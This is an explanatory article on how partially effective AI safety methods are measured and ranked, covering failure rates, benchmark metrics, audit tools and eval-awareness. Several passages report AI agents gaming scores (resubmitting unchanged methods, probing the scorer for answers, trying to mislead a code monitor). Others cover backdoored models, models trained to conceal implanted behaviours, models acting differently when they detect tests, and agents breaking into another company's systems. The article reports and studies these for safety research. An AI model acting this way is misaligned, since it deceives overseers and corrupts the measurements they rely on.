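# Ranking partially effective AI safety methods when none is foolproof

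## What it means for a safety method to work only some of the time

AI safety research looks for ways to stop AI systems from causing harm. Its techniques range from training methods to filters that developers add around a trained model, and all of them fail in some cases. Developers release AI systems anyway, and research groups have to decide which techniques to keep working on, so both need a way to rank methods they cannot fully trust.

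A safety method is any technique meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, whether by training, testing, monitoring or restricting it. Alignment is a narrower idea. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of a developer, a user or a whole society. A well aligned system may still do harm by mistake. Some safety methods try to produce alignment, and others limit the damage a badly aligned system can do, for example by denying it access to the outside world.

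A method's failure rate is the share of a stated set of cases in which it does not prevent the harm it targets. If a filter stops 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests, its failure rate on those requests is 5%. On 1,000 requests from someone else, it may be 1% or 60%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines a failure mode as any condition that gives a technique a more than trivial chance of failing to keep a system safe. Human raters' inability to tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one is a failure mode of any method that learns from their ratings. A method can have a serious failure mode and still have a low measured failure rate, because a condition that rarely occurs in a test adds almost nothing to the rate, however badly the method does under it.

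### The main methods

The most widely used method for shaping a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those ratings. They then train the original model further towards answers that the reward model scores highly. With AI feedback, another AI model does some or all of the rating, judging answers against principles written by people.

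Debate and weak-to-strong training both address the worry that people won't be able to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels the examples a stronger model learns from, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In early experiments this happened on some tasks but not others, according to Dung and Mai.

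Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. Researchers hope to use it to spot dangerous reasoning and sometimes to alter that reasoning. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that read a user's requests and the model's answers, and block any they classify as harmful. In an alignment audit, investigators examine a trained model for hidden goals or other unwanted tendencies.

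Failure means different things for different methods. RLHF fails when the trained model does harm, a classifier fails when it lets a harmful request or answer through, and an audit fails when the investigators clear a model that has the fault they were looking for. An audit also doesn't fix the faults it finds, so its value depends on what the developer does after a bad result.

### What is known about current safeguards

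The International AI Safety Report is probably the closest thing the field has to a common assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts took part, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues concluded that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". Developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overt harms, such as a model giving instructions for a crime.

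The survey behind this conclusion covers 17 kinds of safeguard and lists a limitation for each. Content filters, which include input and output classifiers, are among the best. They are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. RLHF is effective at teaching models beneficial behaviour, but too much optimisation for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic (inclined to flatter users). Interpretability tools might one day support firmer assurances of safety, but current ones rely on assumptions and are rarely competitive with other approaches in practice.

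The assessment changed little between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Dung and Mai quote the 2025 edition as saying that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. According to the 2026 edition, attacks on safeguards had become less successful but still worked at a relatively high rate. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and later events don't support a more favourable assessment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A UN scientific panel found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

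Bengio and colleagues compare the 17 safeguards in words, without ranking them or giving failure rates. They note that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. A developer can learn from the comparison that every safeguard sometimes fails, but will need other sources to find out which fails least.

### Three meanings of "95% of the time"

If a developer says a safety method works 95% of the time, it may stop 95 of every 100 attempts to cause harm, with the failures scattered at random. Or it may work completely on 95 of every 100 AI systems and not at all on the other five. Or it may always fail under a few conditions, which happened to make up 5% of the test, and always work under the rest.

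All three patterns are realistic. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may comply with a request it has refused when the user sends it again. Failure by system is more of a worry with training methods, because one training run may turn out well and another badly. The United Nations panel, in the brief that Common Dreams quotes, distinguishes random mistakes, which developers can often reduce by making a system more competent, from actions that consistently serve a goal in conflict with the user's intentions. Greater competence can make that second kind of behaviour worse.

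A safety method may fail only under certain conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. Dung and Mai summarise a more serious example from 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which a model had a backdoor that made it misbehave if, and only if, its prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, further training on harmless outputs and training against known attacks were together not enough to remove the backdoor.

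Suppose 100 AI systems each receive 1,000 dangerous requests, 950 in English and 50 in a language that is rare in the training data. Under any of the three meanings, the systems give harmful answers to about 5,000 of the 100,000 requests, an overall failure rate of 5%. The table shows how much the difference between the meanings matters by comparing two people who each make ten attempts on one system. The first picks a system at random and writes in English, while the second knows where the method is weak and exploits that weakness.

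| What "95%" refers to | Where the 5,000 harmful answers occur | Chance that the first person gets at least one | Chance that the second person gets at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 50 in every system, at random | 40% | 40% (there is no weak spot to know of) |
| Systems | 1,000 in each of five systems, none in the other 95 | 5% | 100% |
| Conditions | 50 in every system, all in the rare language | 0% | 100% |

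If each attempt to get a harmful answer has a 5% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one harmful answer. After a hundred attempts, the chance is above 99%. Where failures are random, a developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by limiting how often anyone can try.

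A limit on attempts does nothing about the five bad systems. Testing each system before release would reveal them immediately in this example because they fail on every request, though real systems with bad goals may be much harder to catch. It also matters a great deal whether the 100 systems belong to 100 separate users or one of them will serve everybody. In the second case, there is a 5% chance that the method protects nobody.

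When the method fails only on requests in the rare language, the 95% figure depends partly on how many of the test requests are in that language. The testers would have measured 100% if they had written only in English, and 50% if they had written half the requests in the rare language. This pattern of failure is the worst one if an attacker knows about it. It may also be the easiest to fix, because a developer who learns of the gap can translate requests before checking them. A gap caused by a hidden trigger is harder to fix because the developer has to find it first.

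The same percentages have different implications when the method's job is to detect misuse instead of refusing it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard faculty member, points out that an attacker needs to get past refusals only once but has to evade detection on every query. If a monitor misses 5% of queries at random, the chance of getting ten past it is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. This huge advantage depends on the errors being random. If the monitor instead misses everything in the rare language, an attacker who writes in that language will get all ten queries past it.

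### Best, good enough, or worth more research

People who compare safety methods ask at least three questions: which method is best, whether the best one is good enough, and which one deserves further research. They often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

Suppose three methods fail in 10%, 20% and 40% of the same test cases, and the intended use can tolerate failure in only 1% of them. The first method is the best of the three on this measure, but it fails ten times as often as is acceptable. A developer who releases the system because it has "the best available protection" has compared the methods with each other without checking whether any of them is reliable enough for the intended use.

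The reliability a safety method needs depends on the harm at stake. The adequacy threshold is the level of remaining risk below which people may train or use a system, and in some industries it is very strict. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* counts reliability in "nines" and credits commercial aviation with seven, or about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per distance travelled roughly a hundredfold. A method that works 95% of the time does not reach even two nines, which is 99%. For ordinary malfunctions, such as invented facts and faulty code, Bengio and colleagues judge that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

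Calling a safety method "best" requires stating a criterion. Dung and Mai give the example of a policy to build only AI systems as capable as those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, so the policy would be very safe if followed. Few would follow it, because they would have to give up nearly everything that makes newer systems valuable. Researchers call this kind of sacrifice a safety tax.

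A low place in the ranking is a poor reason to end research on a method, because further work may improve it more than it would improve a higher-ranked one. The method that fails in 40% of cases may be new, with an obvious fault that nobody has tried to correct, while ten years of work may have left little room to improve the one that fails in 10%. Dung and Mai add that researchers should often prefer a method that fails more often but in different cases from the others, because it adds more to a defence with several layers.

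### Partially effective and hopeless methods

People disagree about whether imperfect safety methods are worth much at all. Some think they are nearly useless against very capable AI, because a system that grows more capable will eventually reach a situation where the method no longer constrains it. They also think that adding a second imperfect method changes little, since a system clever enough to get around one can probably get around both.

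The opposing view is that developers can combine several imperfect methods, and improve each as its faults are found, until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* defends this view by comparing AI safety with computer security, where protection depends on several layers of defence and long work on infrastructure rather than on a single insight.

Even if the two camps agreed on every failure rate measured so far, they would still disagree about whether those rates will hold for stronger systems. Both have an interest in distinguishing partially effective methods from hopeless ones. A partially effective method prevents some of the failures it targets and misses others. A hopeless method gives no useful protection in the conditions its designers intend it for, and no known refinement would change that.

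The conditions a method is meant for matter as much as its score. A watermark is a faint pattern in an AI-generated picture or text that lets software recognise where it came from. Bengio and colleagues consider watermarks useful while noting that people can alter or remove them. A watermark works when someone passes on a picture without thinking about it, but it gives no protection against a forger who knows how to strip it out, so a developer who wanted it for forgers has chosen badly. The value of interpretability also depends on its purpose. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* expresses doubt that it will become reliable enough to monitor or steer AI systems, but recommends it as a diagnostic tool, for example to check which of two training methods leads to more deception.

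The second half of the definition, about refinement, requires knowing why a method fails as well as how often. A classifier that misses 40% of harmful requests because it cannot read certain languages has a high failure rate but an obvious fix. If the developer improves that classifier until it misses almost nothing, but then releases the model it guards for anyone to download, users can run the model without the classifier. Making the classifier more accurate would not solve that problem.

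## Measuring how much a method helps

To measure how much a safety method helps, researchers usually run the same test on an AI system with and without the method. They then combine the two results into one number, and how they do this can change which method ranks first.

### Failure rates and shares of a gap

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an AI agent that retrains language models to remove a known fault. They tested it on sycophancy using other researchers' benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. A small open model gave sycophantic answers 68% of the time before the retraining and 42% afterwards, a fall of 26 percentage points. Dividing that fall by the starting rate gives a relative reduction of 26/68, or 38%.

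Someone who plans to use the model mainly needs to know the 42%. The relative reduction is more useful for comparing methods that started from different systems, but it doesn't show how high the initial risk was. Cutting failures from 60% to 30% and cutting them from 0.2% to 0.1% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the first prevents 300 failures in 1,000 cases and the second prevents one.

Headroom closed is the share of the gap between the untreated system's score and a perfect score that a method removes:

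headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untreated system's score, and the optimum is the best score the test allows. A result of 1 means a perfect score, 0 means no change, and a negative number means the method made things worse. In the sycophancy example, the share of good answers rose from 32% to 58%, so the headroom closed is (58 − 32) / (100 − 32), or 38% again. The two measures always agree when the score is the share of cases without a failure and the optimum is 100%. Headroom closed also works for tests that don't count failures, such as tests of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

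Zhang and colleagues' results for a different fault show how the choice of measure can reverse an order. On a benchmark of political neutrality, where higher is better, retraining raised the score from 45.7% to 70.4%. That is a gain of 24.7 points, slightly less than the 26 points for sycophancy, but it closed 45% of the headroom against 38%, because the model had started closer to a perfect score. (The difference in points is within the margin of error, so only the second comparison suggests much of a difference.)

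Performance gap recovered is the equivalent measure for weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Its baseline is the weak model's score. Its optimum is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers, and that score may be far from perfect. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, the strong model gets 75% under its supervision, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. The strong model has recovered 75% of the performance gap, but it has closed only 37.5% of the gap between the weak model's score and a perfect score, and it still gets a quarter of the questions wrong.

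None of these measures captures a method's side effects. A model that refuses every request, for example, has a failure rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tracked the model's accuracy on general tests and its false positive rate (how often it was overly defensive about harmless requests). Training settings that had worked on their original model cut a second model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%. Their agent avoided this drop by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary material, but sycophancy then fell by little more than 2%.

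### Averaging over several tests

Researchers rarely rely on a single test, so they need a way to combine scores. Suppose one method closes 90% of the headroom on one test and 10% on another, while a second method closes 40% on both. The first method has the higher arithmetic mean (50% to 40%), but the second has the higher geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together (40% to 30%).

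| How the two tests are combined | Uneven method (90% and 10%) | Even method (40% and 40%) | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 40% | Uneven |
| Geometric mean | 30% | 40% | Even |
| Lower score only | 10% | 40% | Even |
| Failures left, if the untreated system fails 50 of 100 cases on the first test and 10 of 100 on the second | 14 | 36 | Uneven |
| Failures left, if it fails 10 of 100 on the first and 50 of 100 on the second | 46 | 36 | Even |

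Counting the remaining failures is the most natural choice when a developer knows how often each kind of case will come up. The lower score matters more when an attacker can choose the kind of case. The geometric mean is a compromise between the two. It rewards all-round improvement, but a method that closes 95% of the headroom on four tests and none on a fifth scores zero overall.

### Ten failures and about 1,600 methods

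*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used the geometric mean to rank about 1,600 training methods devised by AI agents. The work came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For each of ten alignment failures, the agents tried to retrain a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

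| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately represents as false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
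| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
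| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The table can't show which failures are hardest to fix, because the tests, baselines and target models all differ, and for each failure the researchers chose the model with the most room to improve. They also left out benchmarks on which the untreated model scored 90% or more. Near a perfect score, the share of headroom closed is very noisy. From a baseline of 90%, a three-point gain by chance would count as closing 30% of the headroom.

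For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of earlier research, propose a method and write the training code. A monitoring model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a more capable model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program returned a score. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

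The scores came from three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which the agents tried to score higher by repeatedly adjusting their methods. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the questions. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark entirely hidden from the agents and used it as a held-out test. For jailbreaks, the hill-climbing benchmarks covered three ways of disguising a request, and the held-out test used a different family of attacks. In all ten cases, the leading method beat the untreated model on the held-out test. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

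The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation with the target. A judge then scores the worst thing the target does from 1 to 10. The retrained models did better than the untreated ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. Claude models also devised the methods, so the models testing the methods may share blind spots with those that devised them.

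The researchers also repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains on the held-out tests persisted. But the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is still small. For a more demanding trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. In this trial, however, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score used to measure the gap, so Petri was not an independent check as it had been for the small models.

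### What the capability check could miss

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the target model's general abilities. They measured these with 300 academic knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems, and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed if the treated model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untreated model's.

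The intervals are wide because the tests have so few questions. The researchers estimate that a model could lose up to about 11 to 13 points on a test and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The winning method against reward hacking closed 96% of the headroom but also lowered the mathematics score by ten points.

Each of these falls could be noise on its own, but all of them together probably aren't. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 such studies. The true odds are less extreme, because that calculation assumes independent results, and these all share the same prompts and some share a target model. Even so, it is better to think of these methods as trading some ability to follow instructions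 for safety than as improving safety with no downside. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their check, which they say rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, each of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

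The researchers warn against treating this as a direct contest. The agents could see a method's score and try again, whereas the humans could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure, which biases it upwards.

This bias arises because every score is partly luck, and the highest score is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose 150 methods have no effect, and the target model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. The best of 150 independent scores will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true 50%, so the winner will score about 59%. Measured against a baseline of 50%, it will seem to have closed 18% of the headroom.

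The real bias in the August results is probably smaller, because a method needed high scores on several benchmarks at once, and good luck on all of them is less likely. The standard remedy is to test the winner again on new questions. The researchers chose the leading methods without using their held-out scores, and those methods still beat the baseline on the held-out questions. For the Petri audits, however, the researchers picked the leading method with the best held-out score, which made the held-out test part of the selection. They therefore treat Petri as the final test, since they didn't use it to select anything.

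The agents also exploited the bias. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One of these resubmissions ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the model that checked their code, but none of those attempts ranked as high.

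A fair comparison has to treat both sides alike. In its summary of the work, Anthropic compares the 85% of the deception gap closed by the agents with the 20% closed by six human researchers. But the 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller lead than the fourfold one between the averages.

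### An almost perfect score that did not transfer

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried automating research on weak-to-strong training in April 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on judging which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

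The methods helped less on tasks other than the one the agents had used to develop them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different top performer, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task. By their account, nobody tried the 97% method at production scale. The researchers suspect they implemented the idea poorly, because it relies on the untrained model having clear preferences between answers, and their simple way of extracting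 those preferences gave a weak signal. The result shows that 97% on small models is weak evidence of success on large ones, though one unsuccessful attempt can't establish that the approach fails on large models.

The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted the correct answers from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

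Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions and acknowledge that their test set in effect became part of the development process. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Harder questions of the same kind did not expose the shortcuts either, because the same patterns held in them. They recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, as the August study did with its hidden benchmarks.

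### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Percentages become less informative when a method passes a test without a single failure. Suppose a system behaves safely in all 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

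As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure bound the failure rate at roughly 3/*n*. It takes about 3,000 such trials to bound the rate at 0.1%, and about 3 million to bound it at one in a million. A developer who has run only 300 such trials and then serves a million similar requests can't rule out thousands of failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent, which 300 trials made from thirty rewordings of each of ten questions would not be.

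Developers can learn more from the same questions by measuring how close the system came to failing. A model's answers to the same question vary randomly, so each question has some chance of producing the bad behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the question's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by asking the question many times, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer.

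If the questions in a deployment have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Small probabilities add up over many questions. If each of 100,000 questions has an independent 0.003% chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 95%.

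Much of the danger usually comes from a few questions with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues estimate the probabilities of these questions by extrapolating from the worst ones in the test. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, among such high scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line and extend it to the score that only one question in, say, 100,000 would exceed. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst question in a deployment of 100,000 questions.

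In experiments on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, the researchers used 900 questions about making dangerous substances to forecast the risk among 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed the scores were normally distributed, underestimated 72% of the time.

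Even if a forecast is off by a factor of ten, a developer can still use it to judge whether to worry about a thousand uses or a billion. The method's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to deployments about 1,000 times the size of the test. They also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of question, so their forecasts don't cover an attacker who studies the model and adapts.

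### When a model recognises the test

All the measures above rely on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Language models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some then behave differently.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases, both in tests and in real use. After safety training, it never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, but otherwise behaves as before. If it recognises 60% of test cases and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests, its failure rate will be 8% in tests and 18% in real use. Researchers will report a relative reduction of 60%, when the reduction in real use is only 10%. Another method that reduced real failures by a third, but test failures by less than 60%, would rank lower despite helping more in real use.

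Tests can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real situations. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it meets while working on a long task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

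In 57% to 84% of the test cases, and 5% to 23% of the real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, it succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because a genuine warning can look like such an instruction.

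Those figures alone can't show that the guesses caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment in which they told models about the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct aim raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong aim lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test can spoil the measurement. However, according to Infobae, the researchers caution that six models are a small sample and that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

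Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newer models, may cheat less when told that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, who chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier trials. The result comes from one task, so it can't show how common the effect is.

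The problem is likely to grow. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) sets out the company's main ways of testing its models and the weaknesses of each. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found each generation of models to be better at detecting tests, so a test that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. More capable models more easily spot invented data, inconsistent tool results, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. They can even recognize simulations that start from real conversations.

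Comparing a method's score on an old model with its score on a new one is risky, because the new model may have fewer faults or may only be better at recognising the test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a related concern from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Researchers usually measure recognition by counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested, which misses cases where the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

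Developers can reduce this distortion but not eliminate it. Hsu and Arnesen have begun tracking the difference between test results and real use, which gives some idea of how far to trust a score. In trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the target model more likely to recognise a test. If a method fails this check, its safety score could come from better behaviour or from better detection of tests, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

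## Testing methods side by side on the same models

If two studies report different scores for two safety methods, the difference may have little to do with the methods. A fair comparison should test both on the same models, because any method looks good on models with obvious faults. It should also give both the same budget of time, computation and attempts. Chen and colleagues' comparison of AI agents with human researchers, for instance, gave the two sides unequal budgets. The same people or AI agents should use both methods, since a skilled user can get good results from a mediocre tool, and the comparison should judge both by the same definition of success.

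*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) meets most of these conditions. It uses 56 language models built with known hidden faults and measures how often an AI investigator finds the fault with each of 13 sets of tools. All the tools are for alignment audits.

### Models with a known secret

Each of the 56 models has one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Researchers call a model with an implanted fault a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

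Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audits, every model ran with a standing instruction that it was PRISM-4.

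Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked about it, which would have made the audits too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and demonstration-trained models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models to keep their behaviour secret. In a milder version, the models learned to imitate answers that another AI model had edited to remove confessions. In a stronger version, they also learned to avoid the original confessions, and confession rates fell to about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

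The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another AI model judged any of the ten to be right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each configuration, or 896 audits per configuration and 11,648 in all.

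The targets, investigator and definition of success were therefore the same for every tool. The budgets were only partly equal, because the 25,000-token limit covered the investigator's writing but not the output of its tools. Some tools could send the target 100 prompts in a single step, while an investigator using plain chat had to write each message itself. Part of any advantage those tools have may come from the extra computation.

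### The overall ranking

Most of the tools are either black-box or white-box. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, and three of them change the usual format of a conversation. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any chat. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Each of these three tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the investigator receives all the results at once.

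White-box tools read or change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honest answers. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features people can interpret. Activation oracles are language models that describe another model's activations in words.

| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
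|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The gaps of a point or less between plain chat and the unscaffolded tools could easily be chance. The scaffolded tools' lead is far too large to be chance, at least on these models. It is less certain to hold for other hidden behaviours, because 14 behaviours are a small sample however many times the investigator tries to find them.

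The success rule is generous. The investigator gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, and every target has a hidden behaviour. In a real audit, the investigator doesn't know whether there is one to find. A later study, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), gave a different automated auditor samples of answers from the original Llama model, in which nobody had implanted anything. Under two of the prompts, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden behaviour only about half the time. A tool that leads investigators to suspect everything could do well on AuditBench but raise false alarms for a developer whose model is sound.

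### How the order depends on the target

Results differed greatly between groups of models, which the averages don't show. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training and 82.6% on those with the stronger kind. Its overall average was 58.0%, and the four groups are equal in size, so its average on the demonstration-trained models was only about 31%. The researchers suggest that the tool works well on document-trained models because it has them process plain text, as they did in training.

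Demonstration-trained models with the stronger secrecy training were the hardest to audit. Their average success rate across tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder secrecy training. Nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than plain chat on the hardest group, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 audits per tool in the group, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

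For the five white-box tools, even the direction of the effect depends on the target:

| How the models acquired the behaviour | Secrecy training | Average of white-box tools compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point apart |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

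A researcher who had tested only the first group of 14 models would have concluded that white-box tools help. That conclusion might also have been too favourable because Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of these 14, so the group isn't a proper held-out test. None of the 12 had the stronger secrecy training.

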